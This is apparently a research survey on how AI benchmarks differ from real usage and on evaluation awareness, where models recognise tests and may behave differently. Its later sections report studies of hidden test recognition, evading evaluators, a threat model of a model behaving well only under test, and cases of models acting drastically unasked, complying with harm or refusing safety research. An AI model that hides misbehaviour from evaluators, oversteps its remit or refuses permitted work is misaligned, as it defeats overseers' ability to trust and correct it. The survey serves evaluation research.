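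The ratio shows that the benchmarks are narrow, but a narrow benchmark can still be realistic. Suppose the telephone company's traffic covers ten equally common subjects, and two messages have an average similarity of 0.19 if they share a subject and 0.04 if they don't. The company builds a test entirely from billing messages written by real customers. These have an average similarity of 0.19 to one another and 0.1 × 0.19 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.055 to the traffic as a whole, the same figures Kaur found with embeddings. An ideal classifier would label every billing message as a test item. It would be right about all of the test items and 90% of the traffic, which gives a balanced accuracy of 95%.

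Kaur also computed the sliced Wasserstein distance and the MMD, which do account for how varied the real queries are. The benchmarks were between 0.014 and 0.020 from the real queries and between 0.014 and 0.022 from each other. AdvBench is about as far from HarmBench as either is from ordinary chat, which is odd for two collections with the same purpose. Measuring the same distances between two samples of ordinary queries would show how much of that 0.02 is sampling noise.

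Kaur claims only that the two benchmarks don't represent ordinary traffic, which hostile test sets aren't meant to do. A deployed model also receives deliberate attacks and requests that look like misuse, some of them in other languages, encoded or framed as role-play. If attacks made up 1% of a company's traffic, a test set made of exact copies of those attacks would have a TV of 0.99 from the traffic as a whole. Kaur thinks collecting a large sample of real attacks is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

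### What people ask for

Public chat collections skew toward casual use, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), which describes a pilot that gave outside researchers aggregate data on Claude use. Studies of a company's full logs avoid this skew, but outsiders can't rerun them.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is the largest such study for ChatGPT. The researchers sampled about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025 and had a language model classify one message from each, so that no researcher read any of them. The sample excludes business accounts, people who gave their age as under 18, logged-out users and anyone who had opted out of sharing messages for training. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to work. Practical guidance, information seeking and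 writing made up about 77% of conversations. Over the whole period, tutoring or teaching accounted for 10.2% of messages, computer programming for 4.2% and mathematical calculation for 3%.

Benchmarks for agents have a very different mix of tasks. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) collected 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. They had a language model match a sample of the tasks to O\*NET, a US government database of occupations and the activities each involves. The tasks were overwhelmingly computer and mathematical work, mainly programming, although that category accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. Management accounted for 1.4% of the examples and legal work for 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. Wang and colleagues attribute this to benchmark designers favouring tasks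 that are easy to specify and check.

However, comparing benchmarks with employment gives a different result from comparing them with AI traffic. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) reports that computer and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of usage. Management accounts for 4% of sessions, compared with 7% of US jobs. A set of benchmarks with a lot of programming and little management therefore resembles Claude's traffic more closely than it resembles the labour market.

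Programming makes up 4.2% of ChatGPT's consumer traffic. The total variation distance (TV) between that traffic and a test set containing only programming tasks is therefore at least 1 − 0.042 = 0.958, so the best balanced accuracy is at least 97.9%. Chatterji and colleagues cite an earlier study in which programming made up 33% of work-related conversations with Claude. Against that traffic, the same test set's TV is at least 0.67 and the best balanced accuracy is at least 83.5%. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the difference between the two products partly to who uses them and partly to the fact that the earlier study included only queries that might involve a job.

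Topics can also be compared by counting how many kinds of work the benchmarks cover, but the count depends heavily on who labels them. Wang and colleagues found tasks for 35 of O\*NET's 41 general work activities (85.4%). *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) assigned 452 public benchmarks to the same 41 activities and found that they covered only 24. The other 17 were physical or managerial. Wang and colleagues found more activities with less than a tenth as many benchmarks, probably because they labelled individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. They also note that many of O\*NET's categories fit digital and physical work equally well, so a computer task can count towards an activity that people mostly do with their hands. Neither count measures how many tasks each activity has.

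*Working with AI* (2025), which draws on usage logs to estimate how well AI suits different occupations, notes that benchmarks evaluate success more thoroughly than its own log-based proxies do. But it also says that benchmark tasks are hand-crafted and may not match the true distribution of use.

### Climate questions

Questions within one specialist field are alike enough to compare by purpose and form as well as topic. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) makes this comparison between ClimaQA and about 6,000 real queries. ClimaQA is a benchmark of about 3,000 graduate-level questions that language models generated from textbooks. Experts had checked 540 of them. Half of the real queries were opening messages about climate change from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and half were questions that members of the French public had asked a specialised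 climate assistant. A language model labelled each question by topic, by what the person wanted and by the form of answer they expected.

The share of questions about atmospheric science was about 63 percentage points higher in the benchmark than among user queries. Climate policy and the energy transition, which users often asked about, were almost absent from the benchmark. Fact lookup made up as much as 60% of the benchmark, around 40 points more than in the real queries, where people more often wanted advice or help with writing. Benchmark questions also called for single values, brief statements and multiple-choice answers, while users mostly wanted paragraphs and lists, with gaps of up to 37 points.

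Using topic alone, the best possible classifier could tell benchmark questions from real ones with a balanced accuracy of at least 81.5%. The two sets also differ in purpose and answer form, and these differences remained when Liu and colleagues looked only at questions about atmospheric science. An evaluator who fixed the benchmark's mix of topics would therefore still have a set of textbook questions.

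The topic mixes of the three sources of real queries were much closer to one another, with cosine similarities from 0.94 to 0.98, even though one source was a French climate service and the others were general chatbots. This makes it less likely that the gap comes from a peculiarity of one chat collection. Questions posted in four climate forums on Reddit also had a topic mix similar to that of the chatbot queries, so evaluators who have no traffic may be able to use forum questions for comparison. The main limitation is that both sets of test questions come from ClimaQA.

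### Exam prose and simulated users

A test can cover the right subjects and still be worded differently from real prompts. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) describes the prompts in prominent benchmarks as highly formal, like standardised tests or technical documentation, while real users write conversationally and leave things unclear. Anthropic estimated how many years of education a reader would need to understand each user prompt in the logs. The average was over 16 years for requests that led to an academic paper and under 10 for those that led to a recipe or personal guidance, so a test set written in any single style, including formal prose, would probably match only some real traffic.

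Some evaluators try to get more natural conversations by having a language model play the user. Mehri and colleagues compared 24 such simulators with real users, using 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat. For each conversation, they gave the simulator a summary of what the real user had wanted and let it pursue the same goal with an assistant. Because the goals matched, topic could not explain much of the result, and the remaining differences were mostly in behaviour.

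The embedded behaviour descriptions had six headings. Four covered how the user made requests, reacted to answers, supplied background and wrote. The other two used standard schemes to label what each message does. The table shows the logistic regression's accuracy on these embeddings for five of the simulators.

| Simulator | Accuracy, coding | Accuracy, writing | Jensen–Shannon divergence, coding |
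|---|---|---|---|
| UserLM-8b, trained on real chats | 90.9% | 92.7% | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.7% | 96.8% | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | 97.2% | 0.25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.3% | 99.1% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 99.3% | 99.6% | 0.61 |

The last column gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which, like MAUVE, compares the cluster shares P and Q of the two samples. It is the average of KL(P‖M) and KL(Q‖M), where M is the even mixture of P and Q. It is 0 when the shares are identical and about 0.69 when the samples have no clusters in common. Two matched samples of real users had a divergence of 0.03 in coding.

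Accuracy broadly agreed with five other measures, including this divergence and MAUVE, with rank correlations of at least 0.80 in absolute value. But accuracy can't rise much when it is already near 100%. Between GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-2B, the divergence in coding more than doubled while accuracy rose by less than five points. The two measures also disagree about UserLM-8b. It was the hardest simulator to tell from real users by accuracy, but its divergence from them was larger than GPT-5.4's. UserLM-8b's scores are doubtful, though, because its training data came from WildChat and overlap with the conversations in the comparison. The divergence is more informative than accuracy for ranking test sets that a classifier already separates from real traffic with over 90% accuracy.

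The simulators came fairly close to real users in how they made requests and supplied background. They differed most in writing style and in what each message did. How visible these differences are without the descriptions depends on the task. For GPT-5.4, the divergence between the raw conversations was only 0.05 in coding but 0.28 in writing, where style presumably makes up more of the text. When a writing assistant is tested with simulated users, even a classifier that reads only the plain transcripts should therefore score high.

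### Turns, tools and supplied text

The number of turns depends on the product as well as the task. In Anthropic's data, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article in Claude's chat and Cowork products took 13 rounds. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median session that produced one contained a single human prompt, although the requests were similar. A test that asks for an article in one prompt is therefore close to how people use Claude Code for this task but far from how they use chat and Cowork.

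Many real requests also come with material attached. In about two thirds of the writing conversations that Chatterji and colleagues studied, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate, summarise or otherwise modify text they had supplied. A test prompt such as "write an email declining an invitation" has the right topic but lacks the draft that most users would have pasted in. Other messages make no sense without the conversation before them, so Chatterji and colleagues gave their classifier up to ten earlier messages as context.

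The tools available to a model can differ between tests and real use even when the prompts are identical. Developers usually run benchmarks through an API, which lets a program send prompts directly to the model. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) notes that standard practice still relies heavily on such controlled runs, and puts the same questions to models through the API and through chat interfaces, with web search on and off. A classifier that compares only the questions would score 0.5 because the questions are the same. But with search on, the model may read several web pages before it answers. For a product with search, the sample has to include what the tools returned, or the score won't reflect this difference.

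### How fast the traffic moves

Real use also varies by time of day, day of the week and time of year. In Anthropic's data for spring 2026, personal conversations made up around 35% of chat and Cowork use on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Almost any test set would seem to have too few tax questions if it were compared with traffic from a single week in mid-April.

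Slower changes in use matter more for a result that people will quote for months. The ten most common tasks on Claude.ai made up 19% of its traffic in February 2026, down from 24% three months earlier, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Chatterji and colleagues report that between July 2024 and July 2025, writing fell from 36% to 24% of ChatGPT use and technical help fell from 12% to about 5%, while information seeking rose from 14% to 24%. Across all topics, the total variation distance between the two mixes is about 0.19. An unchanged test set that exactly matched the July 2024 topics would have been that far off a year later.

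The table puts these comparisons on one scale. Researchers measured the accuracies for simulated users and for the public chat collections. The other figures are calculated from the largest difference in shares, so a classifier that read the full text would probably be more accurate.

| Comparison | Where the difference lies | Best balanced accuracy is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chats on weekdays and at weekends | Topic | About 57% |
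| ChatGPT messages in July 2024 and a year later | Topic | About 60% |
| Pairs of public chat collections, users' words only | Topic and wording | 63% to 87% |
| Climate benchmark and real climate queries | Form of answer | 68% |
| The same | Purpose of the question | 70% |
| The same | Topic | 81% |
| Programming tasks and work-related Claude conversations | Topic | 83% |
| Simulated and real users with the same goals | Wording and behaviour over several turns | 91% to 99.6% |
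| Programming tasks and consumer ChatGPT messages | Topic | 98% |

A new score is best compared with a row whose classifier used similar information. If a classifier given only topic labels reaches 60% accuracy, the difference is about as large as a year's change in ChatGPT's traffic. For a classifier that reads the full text, 60% would be lower than the accuracy for any pair of public chat collections.

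## When the evaluated model can tell the difference

An outside classifier can separate test prompts from traffic without affecting the test results. But the evaluated model has to respond to those prompts, and if it recognizes the test from them, it may treat the same request differently in the test than in use. If it does, covariate shift no longer holds for requests.

Suppose the telephone company tests how often its assistant promises refunds that the policy forbids. The assistant does this in 1% of the conversations it takes for tests and in 5% of the others. If it takes 80% of test conversations and 20% of real ones for tests, the rate is 1.8% in the test and 4.2% in use, even if customers ask for exactly the same things in both. In general, let a and b be the shares of test and real conversations that a model takes for tests, and let h₁ and h₀ be its rates of bad behaviour when it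 suspects a test and when it doesn't. Then

test rate − rate in use = (a − b)(h₁ − h₀).

The formula treats suspicion as either present or absent and assumes that nothing else about the test affects behaviour. It separates *recognition*, a − b, from *reaction*, h₁ − h₀. If either is zero, the test rate is correct. Nearly all measurements of evaluation awareness estimate recognition, but most of the disagreement about their value concerns reaction.

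### Asking the model

In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as tests or real use. The best AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts. Li and colleagues built on that work with EvalDetectBench, which has newer tests and more varied examples of real use.

EvalDetectBench contains 746 transcripts, 413 from 29 benchmarks and 333 from public records of real use, such as coding sessions and shared chats. Each of 12 models reads every transcript and answers up to five questions about it, for example whether the aim was to get a practical task done or to measure a model's performance. A transcript's score is the share of answers that point to an evaluation.

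The AUCs ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among each company's closed models, the newest scored highest. The ROC-curve argument that gave a minimum for total variation distance also implies that a model with an AUC of 0.89, at the best cut-off, flags test transcripts at least 53 percentage points more often than real ones.

The wording of the questions affects the result. Needham and colleagues chose five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and put them to every model. Li and colleagues instead chose the best questions for each model from a list of 20, which raised the AUC by up to 0.08 for some models and not at all for others. Two questions about the same transcript can get opposite answers. On two benchmarks built from realistic work, GPT-5.4 answered at most 5% of the time that the motive was to measure a model. When asked whether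 the transcripts came from a benchmark or from production, it chose the benchmark more than 89% of the time. Both answers are reasonable, since a benchmark can contain practical tasks.

The published AUCs may be slightly too high or too low. They cover the full set of transcripts, including the one-fifth that Li and colleagues used to choose the questions, which probably inflates them a little. But the "real use" group includes 20 prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers. A model can reasonably call these prompts tests, but doing so lowers its AUC.

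A more serious problem is that real transcripts contain a model's replies, and their style affects the verdict. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues took real coding sessions from six models and had each of the six judge about 50 sessions from every model. Although every session was real, the identity of the model that wrote the replies explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores, and all six judges rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the most like real use.

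Having the judging model rewrite the end of each session did not help. The writer still explained between 8.4% and 11.3% of the variance, even after the judge had replaced the last nine messages. Li and colleagues also tested sessions cut down to the user's first message and one reply. The writer explained 2.8% of the variance with the original reply and 1.0% with a reply written by the judge, so most of the effect comes from style rather than from what users asked. An evaluator who takes real transcripts from whatever models are available may therefore be measuring whether the model recognizes a writing style. Li and colleagues recommend using real transcripts from the same model family as the model under test.

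Asking also puts the idea of a test into the model's context. This doesn't affect the AUC if it raises the model's suspicion equally for tests and real use, but suspicion may rise more for ambiguous transcripts. The method also relies on honest answers, and Li and colleagues know of no work that has checked whether models answer honestly. Even an honest answer doesn't show that the model noticed the test while it was working.

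### Comparing transcripts in pairs

The realism win rate comes from showing the model a test transcript and a real one together. If the model's choices are consistent, the win rate is 1 minus the AUC, so a win rate of 10% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.90.

A perfectly realistic test wins 50% of its comparisons with real transcripts only if those transcripts are of the same kind. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut real coding sessions off partway and had one model continue them as an audit of another. They asked a judge model to compare the results with a separate set of 30 real sessions. The continued sessions won 42% of the time, and audits invented from scratch won 29%. The original sessions won only 43% even though they were entirely real, so an audit could not be expected to do better than that against this comparison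 set. The 43% figure is rough because it rests on ten sessions, and win rates varied a lot between sessions.

In their main experiment, Ahlqvist and colleagues compared every audit with the same 20 WildChat conversations. Some audits had the model act as an agent for up to 30 turns, so a model may be able to pick out the audit by its length and many tool calls, whether or not it is realistic. A very low win rate therefore may not mean that an audit is unrealistic.

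Souly and colleagues avoided much of this problem by matching the tasks. They summarised real Claude Code sessions from their own institute, had a simulated user bring the same tasks to each model, and asked the model to pick out the simulated session. Most models were right less than half the time, and the best was right 62% of the time. But the real sessions all came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model had produced the simulated sessions it judged, so differences in style may have affected the result.

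The models did much better on scenarios that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research. In their explanations, they often mentioned the high stakes, which the institute's everyday coding sessions lacked. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports a similar result for open-weight models, whose awareness depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the scenario was.

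### Reading internal activity

A *probe* is a simple classifier that works on a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. A probe can be used without asking the model any questions, but it requires access to these activations, which outside evaluators seldom have for closed models.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six open-weight models. They recorded activations for 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and averaged the differences between the paired activations. This average gives a direction in activation space, and a new prompt's score is its position along that direction. At the best layer of each model, the scores separated WildChat prompts from an honesty benchmark with an AUC above 0.7. *Probing Evaluation Awareness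 of Language Models* found that similar probes in Llama 3.3 70B classified existing deception tests as test-like.

These AUCs have the same weakness as an outside classifier's. WildChat prompts and honesty tests differ in subject and format, and a probe may pick up those differences even if the model hasn't concluded that it is being tested. Heidari and colleagues also checked whether models mentioned a test on the prompts with the most test-like scores. The correlation did not exceed 0.19 in any model or layer, and for four of the six models, random directions did at least as well.

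To validate a probe, researchers need to know which prompts the model recognised as tests. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to get this information by training a 27-billion-parameter model to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and never to discuss that belief. They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's activations before it appeared, using ten probes, 22 readouts that translate activations into likely words, and a second model trained to answer questions about activations. None of these methods predicted the symbol reliably.

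The symbol is an imperfect sign of whether the model recognizes an evaluation, though. Once the researchers told the model which fictional model family it belonged to, it produced the symbol on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5% of HarmBench's harmful requests, compared with 14.8% of WildChat prompts. The model seems to have learned mainly to mark exam questions. Donnelly and colleagues consider this an easy case because the cues are so conspicuous, so the methods' failure here suggests they may also fail when the cues are subtler.

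### Counting spoken suspicion

Evaluators can also search a model's answers and written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Developers usually report how often such remarks appear, since measuring this requires no extra questions. But this rate can fall while recognition rises, so it can mislead when seen alone. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations when asked afterwards and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. Between the two models, the share of cases in which the model mentioned testing unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

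The count also depends on how much of the reasoning an evaluator can read. Souly and colleagues recorded no remarks about testing from GPT-5, but they had no access to its reasoning. Even with access, a search can miss unusual vocabulary. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes an early version of o3 that came to use "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be checking its work. OpenAI's researchers found these terms only by reading extensively.

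A model may also stop mentioning tests and still treat them differently. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to add type hints (notes about what kind of data a program handles) more often in tests than in use. They resampled the models' reasoning until it no longer mentioned testing. One model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller one 65 points more often. Because these models had learned the difference in training, the experiment shows that a model can adapt to tests without mentioning them, but not how common this is.

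When a model does mention a test, its behavior still varies with the kind of test it suspects. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* divides one open-weight model's remarks about being tested into suspicions that the user is testing its ability and suspicions that the user is testing its limits. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it suspected a test of ability. A single rate that combines both kinds of suspicion predicts little about what the model will do.

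### Does recognition change behaviour?

Ideally, an experiment would keep the request fixed, change only whether the model believes it is being tested, and measure how its behavior changes. Researchers have tried to change that belief by rewriting prompts and by altering the model's internal activity.

In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite each of 371 role-play prompts seven times in a more natural style, and kept the version that a probe scored as most like deployment. They then gave the original and rewritten prompts to six models. On average, the rewritten prompts drew about 25 percentage points fewer deceptive answers, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13 points. If this happened because the models recognized the original prompts as tests, they behaved worse in tests than they would in use, which is the opposite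 of what people usually fear.

The published example suggests another cause for the drop in deception, because the rewrite also changes the task. In the original prompt, the model plays an employee who wants to spread rumours about a co-worker, and a colleague asks whether the co-worker has been missing deadlines. In the rewrite, a user who wants the co-worker's promotion asks the model how to make the colleague think badly of the co-worker. A model might well agree to play a liar in a story but refuse to help a real person lie. The share of prompts that the probe classed as deployment-like also rose only from 14.8% to 26.4%, which seems too small a change to explain a 25-point drop in deception by itself.

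*Steering* leaves the prompt unchanged. While the model writes, researchers add a direction to its activations, such as the one Heidari and colleagues found, or suppress it. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, where suppressing one direction associated with testing moderately raised misaligned behaviour and reduced talk of being tested. Random directions had much smaller effects, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. But other directions associated with awareness also had much smaller effects, which leaves some doubt about what the effective one represents. Steering can also break a model. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, strong steering made one model return empty answers.

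Hobbhahn reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that removing evaluation awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common and adding it made such behaviour less common. Bharadwaj summarises work by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute in which newer open-weight models mentioned tests more often, which made them look safer than they were. However, Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues that found at most small effects on answers from inserting or deleting remarks about testing in the reasoning of open-weight models. They also cite earlier steering experiments in which the direction of the effect differed between models.

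A model could also behave worse in a test on purpose. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, propose that models sometimes misbehave because they sense that safety researchers want an interesting result. The researchers used a system prompt to tell models that they were deployed, then asked them whether the interaction was an evaluation. The models still said yes 15% to 55% of the time, depending on the model and the style of the text. Text in the style of an AI researcher raised the rate by 13 to 27 percentage points. A system prompt announcing deployment therefore doesn't reliably stop a model from calling an interaction an evaluation. The results are weaker evidence about motives, since a model that says "evaluation" when asked may not have been acting on that belief.

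There is decent evidence that recognising a test changes some models' behaviour in some tests, but there is no general rule for how much or in which direction. An evaluator therefore can't use a recognition AUC of 0.89 to apply a standard correction to the test result.

Souly and colleagues' case study illustrates how this limits a test with no failures. They found no confirmed sabotage by any of four models. An automated grader flagged some cases, but people checked a sample of these and judged every one a false alarm. We would expect this result from models with no inclination to sabotage research, but also from models that had the inclination and recognised the scenarios as tests. Another result has some support from outside the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research in the scenarios, and the researchers twice saw Sonnet 4.5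 refuse to help with their own work.

### Making audits more realistic

If recognising an audit changes how a model behaves, less recognisable audits should give different results. Ahlqvist and colleagues tested this in September 2026 on four models. Before each move in an audit, the auditing model drafted four candidate actions and revised each one twice, using criticism from a copy of the model under test. The copy then chose the action that seemed most like real deployment. The table compares results on 149 scenarios with and without this procedure.

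| Model under test | Realism win rate, ordinary audits | Realism win rate, refined audits | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

The refined audits differed from the ordinary ones in content as well as realism, so the results don't show that three of the models had been hiding bad behaviour in the less realistic audits. The refined audits were longer, applied pressure more gradually and contained fewer blunt requests for harm. In the ordinary audits, Sonnet 4.6 typically received an openly harmful request and refused it. In the refined ones, the harm was part of routine work for a plausible client, and the model often went along with it after noting the problem in its reasoning. That is a worrying result about Sonnet 4.6, but it could have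 occurred even if the model's beliefs about being tested had not changed.

The fall for GPT-5.5 has a similar explanation. Much of its concerning behaviour in ordinary audits consisted of drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It took these steps when it had documents proving wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to drop the matter and could not reach a human. The refined audits never combined these conditions. They also drifted further from their intended scenarios for GPT-5.5 than for any other model, and its score for staying on the scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73.

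The win rates also call for caution because copies of the same model chose the most realistic actions and later judged the finished transcripts. The procedure may have produced transcripts that fit that model's idea of realism. Most of the models could also still recognize the audits easily. Opus 4.8 picked out the refined audit 93% of the time, although it mentioned less often than before that it was being tested.

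Ahlqvist and colleagues tried a second method for coding tasks, running the model inside the software that customers use, such as Claude Code. This raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21% but hardly changed how often models mentioned a test. In another experiment, they started audits with the first messages of 50 real coding sessions and compared each audit with the original session. Holding the task fixed comes closest to isolating the effect of the simulated environment. Even with the task fixed, neither method alone brought the win rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8.

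In Lim and Neo's continued sessions, average realism was nearly the same in all three scenarios, but the behaviours they were looking for occurred in anywhere from 1% to 94% of audits, mostly depending on the scenario. The opportunities an audit gives a model can therefore affect its behaviour far more than a few points of realism, and if a study changes both at once, we can't tell which one changed the behaviour.

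### Whether detection alone undermines a test

Some researchers hold that a test of a model's alignment is reassuring only if the model can't reliably tell the test from deployment. A model with aims its developers would forbid would pass every test if it behaved well whenever it might be in one. A model without such aims would also pass every test, so clean results, however many, would provide no evidence about which model the developers had built.

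*Deployment Awareness* takes this argument further. The patient model only has to recognise some real situations as real, and it can behave well the rest of the time, so it never needs to recognise a test. Suppose that in 1% of real conversations it is certain that it is deployed, and that it can't tell the rest from tests. Its AUC is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, which an evaluator would read as guessing, yet it could do harm in that 1% of real conversations without ever failing a test.

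There is reason to expect such moments. Evaluators can't give an untrusted model a real chance to cause a catastrophe, so they simulate bank transfers or cut off network access. A deployed agent, however, needs some real power to be useful. A test therefore differs from a dangerous deployment in the respect that matters, which is whether the model's actions can do serious damage.

The same constraint makes it hard to disguise a test of dangerous behavior as ordinary use. An evaluator who copies last month's safe traffic gets a realistic test with almost no opportunities for serious harm. Adding them makes the test stand out from the traffic, as happened with the sabotage scenarios. As Ahlqvist and colleagues note of OpenAI's work, replaying real conversations can bring the model's suspicion that it is being tested close to its level in production. But this works only for the kinds of situation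 that earlier models have encountered.

It is also difficult to check how well a model recognises a dangerous deployment before one has happened. Researchers could stage both a deployment and a test and compare the model's behaviour in each, but a capable model might correctly conclude that both were tests.

This argument shows that a difference exists, but not that a particular model can detect it. A model has only its inputs to go on, and a well-simulated bank transfer can return the same confirmation message as a real one. The patient model would have to detect the difference, keep to its plan across a very large number of conversations, and leave no trace in its reasoning or activations. Current models may be far from able to do this.

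The opposing position is that a model's ability to detect tests sets only an upper bound on the problem, and that evaluators also need evidence that the model acts on what it detects. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* separates being aware of a test from behaving differently because of it. In the formula, if reaction is zero, the test rate is correct even when recognition is 1. Newer models have higher AUCs, which suggests that recognition improves with general ability. If a high AUC were enough to discredit a test, evaluators would eventually have to reject every test of every capable model, including models that behave the same in tests and in real use.

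OpenAI's study of o3 offers some support for this position. During one stage of training, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. Yet in many of the test scenarios, misaligned actions stayed about as common or became more common. In a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, only about 0.03% of replies involved reasoning about graders and oversight. A model that can identify tests when asked may seldom consider whether it is being tested otherwise.

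Which position is right depends on what the test is meant to rule out. There is no particular reason to expect a model to hide ordinary faults, such as flattery, carelessness or inventing a refund policy. When testing for these, an evaluator can add or remove signs of a test and disregard a high recognition AUC if the model's behavior doesn't change. This works much less well for deliberate concealment, because a model that hides its aims in tests could also hide its reaction in an experiment designed to measure it. Evidence that today's models react only a little is somewhat reassuring about those models, but it can't establish that a later model, better at both detection and planning, would react as little.

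Evaluators have already had to make this choice. According to *Where We Are on Evaluation Awareness*, Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, could not complete its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because evaluation awareness made the results too hard to interpret.

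## Whether distance has predicted wrong results

Mathematically, a test set can be easy to tell from real traffic and still give the right result. A high classifier score could still be a useful warning if such test sets usually gave wrong results. To find out, researchers need many pairs of datasets with correct answers for both, so they can check whether a model's result changes more between datasets that are farther apart. Much of this research is on models that classify reviews or photographs, because their answers are either right or wrong. Studies of prompts and chat assistants are newer and harder to interpret.

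### Predicting the drop from the distance

In *To Annotate or Not?*, Elsahar and Gallé (2019) studied models that judge whether a review is positive or negative. They collected 23 kinds of review, 21 from Amazon's product categories and the others from Yelp and the film site IMDB. They trained a model on each kind and tested it on the other 22, which gave 506 pairs. For each pair, they also trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of review apart, and converted its error into a version of the proxy A-distance that runs from 0 to 1.

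They fitted a straight line relating distance to the accuracy a model lost on some kinds of review, then used it to predict the loss on a new kind from its distance. These predictions were off by 2.5 percentage points on average, about half the 5.2-point error from predicting the average loss every time.

The predictions improved a little more, to an average miss of 2.15 points, when the classifier read the sentiment model's internal representation of each review instead of the review's text. The reasoning is that a model trained on a task learns to ignore whatever doesn't matter for it. Elsahar and Gallé give the example of a program that finds names in newsgroup messages. The "To:" line shows which group a message came from, but is arguably irrelevant to finding names.

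They then tried to break the method by tagging every review with the dataset it came from. The tag had no bearing on whether the review was positive, but it let a classifier separate every pair of datasets perfectly. Predictions from the text classifier then missed the actual drop by 4.35 points, the same error as always predicting the average drop. The classifier that read internal representations did no better, at 4.6 points, although sentiment models with more layers were less affected. Predictions based on the fall in the sentiment model's confidence still missed by only about 2.8 points. In AI evaluations, a fixed system prompt can act as such a tag.

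Distance was less useful on another task, labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on. The text classifier's predictions were off by 1.24 points, slightly worse than the 1.06 points from always predicting the average drop. The drops on this task varied so little that there wasn't much to predict.

The relationship between distance and drop also differed from one trained model to the next, so an evaluator can't take a line from a published study and apply it to another model. *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (2023) objects that fitting a new line requires several labelled datasets before the evaluator can predict the result on an unlabelled one. Elsahar and Gallé found that three were enough for acceptable errors on reviews. The telephone company would therefore need to work out correct answers for messages from perhaps three earlier products before it could estimate the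 drop on a fourth.

In *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, Deng and Zheng (2020) found an even closer relationship for image classifiers. They made 3,000 altered copies of a collection of handwritten digits and 1,600 of a collection of photographs. In each copy, they replaced the backgrounds and applied three distortions, such as rotation or a change of brightness. The digit or object in each picture stayed the same, so they knew the correct answers. They compared a classifier's accuracy on each copy with the copy's Fréchet distance from the classifier's training images. The rank correlation was about −0.91 for both digits and photographs, where −1 would mean that accuracy always fell as distance rose.

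### Different but no harder

The relationship was weaker on image collections that Deng and Zheng had not made themselves. They fitted a line to the altered copies and used it to predict accuracy on five existing collections:

| Collection | Accuracy predicted from distance | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (digits) | 26.3% | 25.5% |
| USPS (digits) | 50.1% | 64.1% |
| Pascal (photographs) | 83.9% | 86.1% |
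| ImageNet (photographs) | 83.2% | 88.8% |
| Caltech (photographs) | 79.8% | 93.4% |

The Caltech photographs show objects that stand out against simple backgrounds. This makes them easy to classify, but also very different from the training photographs, which have busier backgrounds. The line could only predict low accuracy when the distance was large. A neural network that also received the mean and spread of the image features did better, predicting 89.4% for Caltech, probably because it could learn that some kinds of difference don't lower accuracy.

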